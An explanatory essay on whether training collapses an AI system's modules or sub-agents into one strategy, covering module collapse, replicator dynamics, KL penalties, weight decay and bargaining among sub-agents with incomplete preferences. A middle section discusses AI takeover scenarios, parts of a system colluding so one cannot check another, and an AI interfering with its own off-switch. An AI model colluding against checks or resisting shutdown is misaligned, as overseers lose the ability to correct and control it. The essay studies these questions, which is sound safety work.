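# The convergence objection: does optimization collapse an AI system's diverse parts into one strategy?

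## What the objection claims, and about which kind of system

The convergence objection holds that training an AI system to perform best with the fewest resources removes lasting differences among its parts, so that either one part takes over or all of them become alike. The name is not an established one. In the literature, the same idea appears as worries about module collapse, mode collapse and loss of diversity, and, among people who write about artificial minds with goals, as the claim that sub-agents merge. The usual reply is that the differences often help the system perform, so removing them would lower its score.

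A system for adding numbers might contain three modules: one retrieves memorised sums, one carries digits the way schoolchildren do, and one rounds the numbers and then corrects the result. A router sends each question to one of them. At first all three are inaccurate, but the digit-carrier happens to be right slightly more often, so the router sends it slightly more questions. Training adjusts only the module that answered, so the digit-carrier improves faster and the router sends it even more questions. Eventually the router stops using the other two.

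*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes this loop as module collapse. In its example, data points are scattered around two straight lines, a handful of modules each fit a curve, and a router ends up using a single module for all the points. The system is then stuck in a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

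Gradient descent trains a network by reducing its loss, a number that measures its error. It calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved a little, then moves them all in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer to compare with. The system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Designers can include a penalty for size or computing time in the loss or the reward. Optimization pressure is the push towards whatever scores better once any such penalties are included.

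A sub-system is anything inside a system that an experimenter can alter or remove with a distinct effect on behaviour. A module is a sub-system with its own function. The strictest test for a module is what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to small networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, switching off the neurons that looked specialised for a task produced no double dissociation, a score of 0.00 on their index. Switching off a pattern of joint activity spread across many neurons raised the score to 0.37, and a looser way of choosing the patterns raised it to 0.47. A module can therefore be something the designer didn't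 build as a separate component, and the objection can apply to a single network with no visible parts.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models by averaging, voting or selection. If the models train separately, training can't move work from one to another, and this happens only if someone later drops the weaker ones. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, a learned router and many expert sub-networks train together on one loss. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers a looser system, a "patchwork" in which general intelligence comes from a network of specialised agents. Together, the agents can produce, say, a financial report that none of them could produce alone. No single training run shapes such a network. If convergence happens there, it probably happens because customers stop hiring the weaker agents, which is a much slower mechanism than gradient descent.

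### Four ways for parts to differ

Parts can differ in function. A self-driving car has components for vision, control and route planning, and none could replace another.

They can also differ in strategy, reaching the same answer by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks learned the Clock, a procedure known from earlier work. Others learned a quite different one, the Pizza, and some ran more than one procedure in parallel. Small changes to the settings or the starting weights could change which procedures a network learned. However, the number of strategies depends on how closely one looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits all carry out one algorithm at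 a more abstract level.

Plurality of errors is a separate matter, because two models can follow the same procedure and still get different questions wrong, for instance if they learned from different data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that ensembles generally gain more when their members make different errors, even if there are few members.

Finally, parts can differ in their goals. A generative adversarial network has two halves with opposed objectives. One produces samples, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real data. A part is a sub-agent if it is useful to describe it as having its own preferences. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that higher-level agents consist of sub-agents. The term needs some care because a theorist can formally divide any agent into sub-agents.

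A system can lose one of these kinds of diversity and keep, or even gain, another. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice give the clearest example, a mathematical one, in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022). They studied networks with parallel pathways, all trained on one task with one loss. Every pathway could in principle carry a share of every feature of the data, but in deep networks this seldom lasts. A slight lead in the starting weights grows until one pathway carries the whole of a feature, though different features can settle in different pathways. The network's backup copies collapse into one, while the differences in function between its pathways increase.

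Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that the result depends on the step size. A solution is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it, and gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. Concentrating a feature in one pathway makes the solution sharp. Spreading it evenly over H pathways of depth L multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L − 1), which is about 0.54 for two pathways of twenty layers. With large enough steps, the network first concentrates the feature in one pathway, cannot settle there, and spreads the feature out again. The pathways become redundant again, but they lose their specialisation because they now carry the same features in the same proportions. The proof covers linear networks, and Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear one.

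Using modules equally doesn't guarantee that they differ, either. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that a router may use all its modules while several of them encode the same concept, and that the conventional checks for collapse miss this. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) measured collapse and specialisation separately, on tasks governed by between two and 32 rules. Modular systems trained end to end did badly on both measures, and collapse grew worse as the number of rules increased. Systems with perfect specialisation built in performed better, especially when there were many rules. These results are a difficulty for both sides of the debate, because diversity improved performance but ordinary training failed to produce it.

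*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) reports that ensembles trained jointly on their combined output generally do worse than ensembles whose members train independently, because joint training makes the members' errors look more diverse without making the members usefully different.

### The argument in four premises

Stated carefully, the objection runs as follows.

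1. Training rewards only performance net of cost.
2. For the task in question, one strategy is best.
3. Keeping the other strategies costs something.
4. Training can shift weight to the best strategy.

It follows that enough training leaves only the best strategy in the system. Suppose a system keeps k strategies. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of the work that go to each strategy, with the shares summing to one, let u₁, u₂ and so on be how well each performs, and let c be the penalty for each strategy the system keeps. The system scores w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … − ck. A weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the score is highest when all the work goes to the best strategy and k is 1.

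One can reply by denying premise 2 or premise 3. The case against premise 2 is that the sum above is the wrong way to calculate the system's score. If memorised answers are quickest for small numbers and digit-carrying is safest for large ones, no single module is best for every question, and a system that sends each question to the right module beats all three. If the modules make different mistakes, a vote among them may be right more often than the best module, and the system's score is no longer an average of the modules' separate scores. The case against premise 3 is that an idle module may use almost no resources, or that removing it may take more resources than keeping it. Then c is effectively zero or negative, and the objection no longer gives a reason to expect optimization to remove the spare strategies, although nothing yet guarantees that they survive.

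The other two premises, the first and the fourth, are less secure than they look. Kim and Lee's pathways cast doubt on the first, because the concentrated and spread-out solutions fit the data equally well, and the step size, not the score, determines which one results. Module collapse casts doubt on the fourth. In the adding machine, the digit-carrier won because it was ahead early, and nobody had shown that it was best. *Modular Networks* (2018) reports that a collapsed model fits the data worse than one that has avoided collapse. Module collapse shows that diversity can disappear, but it doesn't support the objection's reasoning, according to which successful optimization causes collapse. Module collapse is a failure of optimization, and a better training method should fix it.

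### Why alignment researchers care

Some alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what their designers intend, have hoped that disagreement within a system would make it safer. Kaj Sotala's Alignment Forum post *Quick thoughts on the implications of multi-agent views of mind on AI takeover*, from about December 2023, responds to the argument that any sufficiently complex system will have too much internal conflict to pursue one goal. According to that argument, people should worry less about a "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that sacrifices everything to a single aim such as making paperclips.

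Sotala accepts that the conflict is real. The mechanism that allocates priority inside an AI might give most of it to the part that thinks about nanotechnology, which might then keep refining theoretical details long after they have stopped mattering. The other parts cannot stop this waste unless they can influence the mechanism, but if they can, each has an incentive to seize it. Humans and organisations have such conflicts too, yet still act largely as if they had unified goals, and an AI trained for one objective might have far less conflict. Sotala ends up thinking that the first superintelligent AI is less likely to take over the world, but is not much reassured, because with enough developers trying, one will eventually build a system that is unified enough.

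One commenter replied with, in effect, the convergence objection, suggesting that sub-agents might "cohere" under enough training, with the most stable goals prevailing. Sotala answered that training might remove outright contradictions, but that thinking about nanotechnology and thinking about people would remain more efficient as separate specialised processes. These views don't really conflict, because the commenter was talking about goals and Sotala mostly about function, and a mind could have many specialised parts serving one goal. The commenter came close to making this point by describing a person who uses an AI program to predict how proteins fold as one agent with a tool rather than two agents.

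Another commenter denied that sub-agents would make an AI any safer, and argued that an AI is dangerous if it pursues a bad goal more competently than humans can resist, whether or not it maximises anything. On this view, relying on internal conflict means hoping that the AI will not work or that its competing goals will cancel out in just the right way. This seems correct, if incomplete, because developers select systems that get things done, and conflict severe enough to protect anyone would usually make the product useless.

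Some measurements bear indirectly on this question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models many times and divided the errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. The share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a share doesn't measure the size of the errors. By this measure, a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as very incoherent, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. Variance also doesn't show that a model contains sub-agents, because a single process with some randomness would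 give inconsistent answers too.

Paul Christiano's interest in plurality is more practical. His *On heterogeneous objectives* defends building systems whose parts are trained for different objectives, against Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice that someone who cannot reach a goal safely with one AI should not imagine doing it with two or more. He first argues that engineers already build this way. Adversarial networks and self-driving cars work without any explicit statement of what the whole system is for, and designers often have no choice, because they cannot turn what they care about into feedback that a learning system can use.

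The serious worry is collusion, which Christiano illustrates with a game in which two agents can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful thief gains 1, but if the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. Agents that meet every day can each let the other steal as long as the favour is returned, so both can steal daily even though the payoffs seem to deter theft. A pessimist concludes that a system with one part trained for X and another for Y will end up pursuing some mixture of X and Y, and that the designer should plan for this from the start. This version of the convergence objection is about goals, and if it is right, one part of a system cannot serve as a check on another.

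Christiano's answer rests on how gradient descent works. Over many rounds, a part trained this way does at least as well as any fixed alternative would have done on the same inputs, apart from a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An alternative that blocks the theft scores better on those inputs, so training pushes the part towards blocking, however the other agent might respond later. This guarantee holds only for convex problems, roughly those whose loss surface has a single valley, and training a neural network is not such a problem. It also covers only parts trained on the immediate result of each action. Christiano concedes the pessimist's point for agents with conflicting long-term goals, and reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward may arrive only at the end, looks closer to that case.

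The convergence objection is different from instrumental convergence, a better-known thesis with a similar name. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the leading statement of that thesis from Nick Bostrom, who says that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In instrumental convergence, different agents share sub-goals but keep different final goals, whereas the convergence objection says that the parts of one system stop being different. Parts of one system could share a sub-goal without merging, as when three sub-agents all seek more computing time for different purposes.

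The two ideas are connected in one way. Thorstad replies to Bostrom that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad does not rob banks to get it. This reply depends on the agent having other goals, so it would be much weaker if training reduced them to one.

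## Why training might leave one winner: selection among rival strategies

The weighted average behind the convergence objection doesn't depend on any particular architecture. If a system picks at random among fixed strategies, using strategy i with probability pᵢ for an average reward of rᵢ, its expected reward is

J = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

This formula is linear in the probabilities. Moving probability ε from strategy 2 to strategy 1 changes J by ε(r₁ − r₂), whether strategy 1 is already used 1% of the time or 98%. The gain from shifting toward the better strategy therefore never shrinks, and only strategies that tie exactly for first place can be mixed without lowering J.

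The strategies might be modules behind a router, or different ways of answering within one language model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. With twenty characters, each answering correctly on a different set of three out of six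 labels, training on three labels produced a model that refused questions with the other three.

The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can select among strategies inside a real network much as the formula predicts. The researchers planted these characters, however, so the experiment leaves open whether ordinary models contain anything similar.

### How quickly the winner takes over

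The location of the maximum would matter little if training took forever to get there. The simplest account of the path comes from replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward across the whole system, which is the same as J. Dividing by pᵢ shows that the logarithm of strategy i's share grows at the rate rᵢ − r̄. Subtracting the same expression for another strategy cancels the average, so the logarithm of p₁/p₂ grows at the constant rate r₁ − r₂. Therefore

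p₁(t)/p₂(t) = [p₁(0)/p₂(0)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

If two strategies earn rewards of 0.60 and 0.55 and start with equal shares, the ratio of their shares at t = 50 is exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1. At t = 100 it is exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and the weaker strategy has less than 1% of the work. A smaller gap in reward would slow this change without preventing it. With a gap of 0.005 instead of 0.05, it would take ten times as long.

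Real training follows this equation only approximately. A system usually stores a score for each strategy and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the replicator equation holds exactly under natural gradient ascent, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each score at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so a strategy's score changes slowly when its share is small. They prove that inferior strategies still eventually vanish. But in the example above, the ratio at t = 100 is only about 6 to 1, and it doesn't reach 148 to 1 until t is about 1,580.

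The delay is much longer when the better strategy starts out rare. If the strategy that earns 0.60 begins with 0.1% of the work, it reaches half of the work at about t = 138 under replicator dynamics and at about t = 10,100 under ordinary gradient ascent. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that with two experts and a starting share of p, the recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/p under replicator dynamics and with 1/p under ordinary gradient ascent. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end with the inferior strategy still dominant, as can happen in module collapse.

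Tied strategies keep their original ratio under replicator dynamics, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, whichever tied strategy is ahead pulls further ahead, provided that some other strategy earns less. They leave open how far this goes, but in their model the leader's share approaches 100% because of its head start, even though its tied rivals are just as good. The scores have a constant sum, and the inferior strategy's score falls without limit, so the tied strategies' combined score must rise without limit. The equations also cap the score of any tied strategy that starts behind, so only the leader's score can keep rising.

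Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that collapse is unavoidable even if all rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support this, because when every strategy earns the same reward, none earns more than the average and the expected update is zero. A different argument is that luck in which attempts succeed could still push one strategy ahead.

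### What a penalty for change preserves

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warned that simply maximising reward "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse" in a language model. Developers commonly add a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all strategies, where qᵢ is the reference model's probability of using strategy i. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If β is the strength of the penalty, training now maximises

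Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best mixture. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one strategy to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to every pᵢ must equal the same number, λ:

rᵢ − β(log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1) = λ

Solving for pᵢ, and choosing the constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

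pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The ratio of two strategies' probabilities at the optimum is (q₁/q₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If the payoffs r₁ and r₂ are 0.60 and 0.55 and the reference probabilities q₁ and q₂ are equal, β = 0.05 gives a ratio of exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1. Reducing β to 0.01 raises it to exp(5), or about 148 to 1.

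This ratio matches the one that replicator dynamics reached at t = 100 because replicator shares at time t are proportional to pᵢ(0)exp(rᵢt). If the system starts from the reference model, these shares equal the penalised optimum with β = 1/t. In this model, adding a KL penalty and training to completion therefore has the same result as leaving out the penalty and stopping early.

So a KL penalty preserves a mixture of unequal strategies only if the differences in reward are small compared with β, and in practice they often aren't. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) notes that β is commonly set to 0.001. With that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 favors the better strategy by more than 10⁴³ to 1, so even a perfectly optimized system would have practically one strategy. Barzdukas and colleagues used β = 0.04 in a variant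 of their experiment where one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on questions that only the Chinese-reasoning character would answer still raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak. A strategy with a probability of one in 10⁴³ would satisfy it, and nobody would ever see it used.

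When two strategies are equally good, the exponential factor is 1, and the ratio stays at q₁/q₂ whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, the optimal model does too. The penalty can therefore preserve existing variety among equally good methods, but it cannot make a rare one more common relative to the others. Preserving that variety also requires a network that can represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network can't, a small β pushes training towards a model that gives the same correct answer every time, because such a model is fully correct and the network can represent it.

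The KL penalty defeats the linear argument, since a mixture is the best solution to the penalised problem. But the mixture gets less reward. With β = 0.05 the example system averages about 0.587, when it could get 0.60. Its diversity survives because the designer has penalised removing it, and nothing so far suggests that the diversity is useful.

### Why idle parts disappear only if keeping them costs something

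A strategy that has almost stopped affecting the network's output may still remain in the network. If a part no longer affects the output at all, changing its weights doesn't change the reward, so the gradient on those weights is zero and training for performance alone leaves them unchanged.

A penalty for each use doesn't remove the losing strategy either. If the strategy with a payoff of 0.60 incurs a penalty of 0.06 for extra computing time, its net payoff falls to 0.54 and the other strategy wins. But the losing strategy incurs no penalty while it is unused. Removing it requires a penalty for keeping it. In neural networks this is usually weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient counteracts it.

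Whether such a penalty favours one circuit or a mixture depends on how it grows with a circuit's strength. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses circuits that give identical outputs on the training data, so that only weight decay favours one over another. In its model, the penalty for running circuit i at strength wᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(2/κ) × Pᵢ², where Pᵢ is the size of the circuit's weights at a standard strength and κ corresponds roughly to the number of layers. Suppose that P is 1 for the first of two circuits and 2 for the second, and that their strengths must add up to 1. If κ = 1, the total penalty is w₁² + 4w₂². This is lowest when the first circuit has strength 0.8 and the second 0.2, which gives a penalty of 0.8, compared with 1 for the first circuit alone. If κ = 4, the total penalty is √w₁ + 4√w₂. The same mixture then gives about 2.7, and the penalty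 is lowest, at 1, when only the first circuit is used.

In general, a penalty that rises more and more steeply with use favours sharing, while one that levels off favours a single winner. The objection's third premise, that keeping the other strategies carries some penalty, is therefore too weak to show that only one will survive. In the model with κ = 1, every circuit survives even though each carries a penalty.

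Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, observed the effect of such a penalty, weight decay, in a network that learned modular addition. When the network had just fitted its training data, it used almost all 256 neurons in its first hidden layer roughly equally. By the end of training, the effective number of neurons in use was about 154. A neuron stayed in use if its learning signal was strong relative to weight decay, the part of its update that didn't come from the gradient. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals to be equally strong for every neuron, the effective number rose to 254 with the same weight decay, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks used the same algorithm, so the first had lost spare capacity rather than a rival strategy.

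Weight decay can also make a network's parts alike. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies small two-layer networks and finds that weight decay first shrinks the neurons' weights and then aligns them with one another. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), researchers removed weight decay from a network that had already learned a task about nested brackets. Accuracy fell by only 0.009, but the network's uniform counting procedure drifted towards separate patterns for different positions. This suggests that weight decay had been keeping the network's solution compressed, with little effect on its accuracy.

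### The assumptions that carry the result

The mathematics of the linear argument is sound, so a critic has to reject one of its assumptions. One assumption is that only one attempt counts. If a system can try several times and keep its best answer, a weaker strategy is worth having when it succeeds where the stronger one fails. Another assumption is that the tasks come from one fixed distribution. Bob was useless on the A questions, but a system that also had to answer B questions would have needed Bob's abilities.

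The argument also assumes that combining strategies brings no gain. If one expert estimates 4, another estimates 8 and the right answer is 5, weighting them 75% and 25% gives the right answer, which neither expert gives alone. Xu and colleagues also study a model in which the experts learn and all share one target. Routing can stay concentrated on a few experts for a long time, but every expert eventually settles at a share above zero. As the experts improve, their combined error shrinks, and so does the pressure to change the routing.

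Finally, the argument assumes that a strategy's payoff doesn't depend on how often the system uses it. Sinha and colleagues break this assumption by dividing each reward by the strategy's current share, which gives rarer strategies a larger payoff. The shares then settle in proportion to the original rewards, so rewards of 0.60 and 0.55 lead to shares of about 52% and 48%. On a grid with four equally good regions, a standard reinforcement learning method concentrated on one, while the modified version covered all four. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) instead adds a reward for diversity to the objective, and proves that its version of replicator dynamics converges to a single mixture in which every strategy keeps a share.

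Rewards that depend on how common a strategy is can also speed up collapse. When there is no answer key, developers sometimes reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so an answer earns more reward simply because it is common. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a version of this reward with an added pull towards using all n answers equally. If the strength of the pull is below 1/n, the answer that was most common at the start almost always takes over, whether or not it is correct. If the strength is above n/(4(n − 1)), the answers stay evenly spread. For ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between the limits, the outcome depends on how dominant the leading answer was at first.

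## Why sub-agents might bargain themselves into a single agent

Selection can remove a strategy regardless of its purpose. Sub-agents have preferences of their own, so they might also merge by bargaining. If two of them keep blocking each other, both may do better by making a deal, and a group that has made enough deals behaves like one agent.

### Preferences with gaps

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility. One of them is completeness, which means that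 given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Completeness is a substantive assumption, though it sounds trivial. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between becoming an accountant and becoming a musician. If they were indifferent, one extra dollar of salary as an accountant would make them prefer accounting. For most people it wouldn't, which means their preferences have a gap and are therefore incomplete. No single number can represent the value of the musician's career, because it would have to equal the numbers for both the original accounting job and the better-paid one, and those two differ.

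A strategy is dominated if the agent prefers the result of another strategy it could have followed. Alignment researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent without a utility function will end up following dominated strategies. Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The most famous one cited, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, identifies which preferences expected utility can represent and isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is about them, but it assumes completeness from the start. The remaining arguments use "money pumps", sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. These work well against circular preferences. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion will pay a penny to trade around the circle and finish with the same pizza. Researchers dispute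 whether anything similar works against gaps in preferences.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley's proposed solution to the shutdown problem fails if gaps tend to close. The problem is how to build a capable AI that doesn't interfere with its own off-switch. Thornley proposes giving the AI gaps between outcomes in which someone presses the switch at different times. Roughly, the AI would then have no reason to use resources to hasten or delay the press.

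### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that gaps in a system's preferences are harmless and that committees are a natural way to describe them. For example, suppose a committee of two changes its pizza order only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap either topping for a pizza with both, but it won't swap one topping for the other. Nobody can pump money out of it, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before. Wentworth concluded that a system can be safe from exploitation without a utility function.

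A committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycle. Each member ranks the options, and the committee accepts a trade only when it lowers no member's utility. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza committee. Wentworth's main real-world example was markets. Whether a market as a whole will trade one good for another depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, who never spontaneously redistribute it. Wentworth also guessed that human minds are more like such committees than like single maximisers.

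Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. Suppose that two traders, Alice and Bob, each have a veto and receive two offers. Under the first, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Bob would have broken even and Alice would have gained two peppers. She could then have given one to Bob, leaving each with an extra pepper. Soares argued that capable traders who want peppers will find a way to get them. Even if they can't make side payments, they can agree on a policy. Suppose they will receive one of two equally likely offers, one that pays Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, and another that does the reverse. Both can expect to gain by promising in advance to accept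 whichever comes.

Soares granted that many existing systems pass up certain gains, and that the traders' utility functions don't determine how they should share their gains. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so there is no meaningful way to add Alice's to Bob's, and the traders also need a shared idea of a fair split. Wentworth was persuaded and wrote a second post with David Lorell to set out the argument.

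### The pizza contract

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David must choose a pizza together, and either can veto any swap. Both rank cheese last and sausage first, but they disagree about some of the toppings in between. The first two columns of numbers below are their utilities. The percentages are the chances that they end up with each pizza if they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

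| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | No contract | Both always yield | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair can't go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. A utility function can't describe the pair's preferences either. If having no preference between two toppings meant they had equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but those two can't be equal because both John and David prefer pepperoni.

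Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This ranking is neither John's nor David's, so neither has taken over the group. The bargaining argument therefore differs from the selection argument, in which one strategy drives out the rest.

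The simple contract reduces the chance of anchovy, which David likes, from 16.8% to 15.2%. With the utilities in the table, David still gains overall, but someone who valued anchovy much more than pepperoni would lose. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this loss by randomising. John always yields, and a random draw when they sign decides whether David must yield too. With these offers, a 7 in 9 chance that David must yield brings anchovy back to exactly 16.8%. The only remaining effect is to move 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them welcome however strongly either feels about anchovy.

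The general argument has the same structure. Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The contract adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities, at least one of them above zero, leaves C exactly as common as before. The contract then only moves probability from A to B. This shift can also change which later trades the system makes, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that these effects should be good on balance if each member values an option partly for what it may lead to.

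If there are no such triples, a utility function exists. One can build it by putting options with no preference between them into the same set, then ranking and numbering the sets. This covers the two cases in nine in which David doesn't have to yield. The pair still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but every other topping is either better than both or worse than both, so the two can share a number. By this test, Wentworth's original committee already had a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system can always improve on strongly incomplete preferences, and that after making every such improvement it is a utility maximiser.

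The last step leaves a gap, because a ranking of pizzas doesn't determine how the pair treat gambles. Expected utility also requires a condition called independence, which Scott Garrabrant rejects. When a commenter raised independence, Wentworth replied that it was unclear what its equivalent would be in this setting. Richard Ngo's "coalitional agency" describes groups whose members stay distinct.

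### Planning ahead instead of signing

Thornley's main objection is that John and David do badly because they judge each offer by itself, not because of the gaps. Thornley suggests they follow a rule called Caprice instead. An agent that follows Caprice rejects any plan if another available plan is at least as good on every member's ranking and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. If John and David hold mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they will make at least the first swap, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, but they won't end up with mushroom. The contract therefore has nothing left to improve, even though the gaps are still there.

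If they can't see ahead, Thornley says, they will never learn that they missed the pepperoni, just as someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket may never learn that it would have won. So they have no motive to change their preferences.

Wentworth answered that an agent can think about the future without knowing which offers it will receive. Thornley responded by treating the first swap as a gamble. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, the pair compare keeping mushroom with an even gamble between anchovy and pepperoni, and take whichever they prefer, if they prefer either. Another commenter thought that keeping mushroom must still be a mistake, because the pair could have had pepperoni if the later offer came, and otherwise anchovy, which is no worse than mushroom.

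As Thornley pointed out, the principle behind this complaint leads to cyclic preferences. According to the principle, being a musician beats an even chance of a slightly worse musical career or a slightly better accounting career. That gamble beats being an accountant. Being an accountant beats an even chance of a slightly worse accounting career or a slightly better musical career, and that gamble beats being a musician. This seems a good reason to reject the principle, although the right rule for extending incomplete preferences to gambles is still debated. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss one candidate in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

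Gustafsson has a different objection. Suppose an agent gives up A for B and can then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley's agent refuses because it remembers turning down A. Gustafsson replies that A is no longer available by then, and nothing still on offer is better than the worse version, so the agent has no reason to refuse it. This may be right about rational choice, but it matters less for predicting what a trained system will do, since training could produce a system that sticks to its plans whether or not each step is rational on its own. Such an agent also loses little by sticking to a plan, because the plan only has to settle choices between options that the agent doesn't rank.

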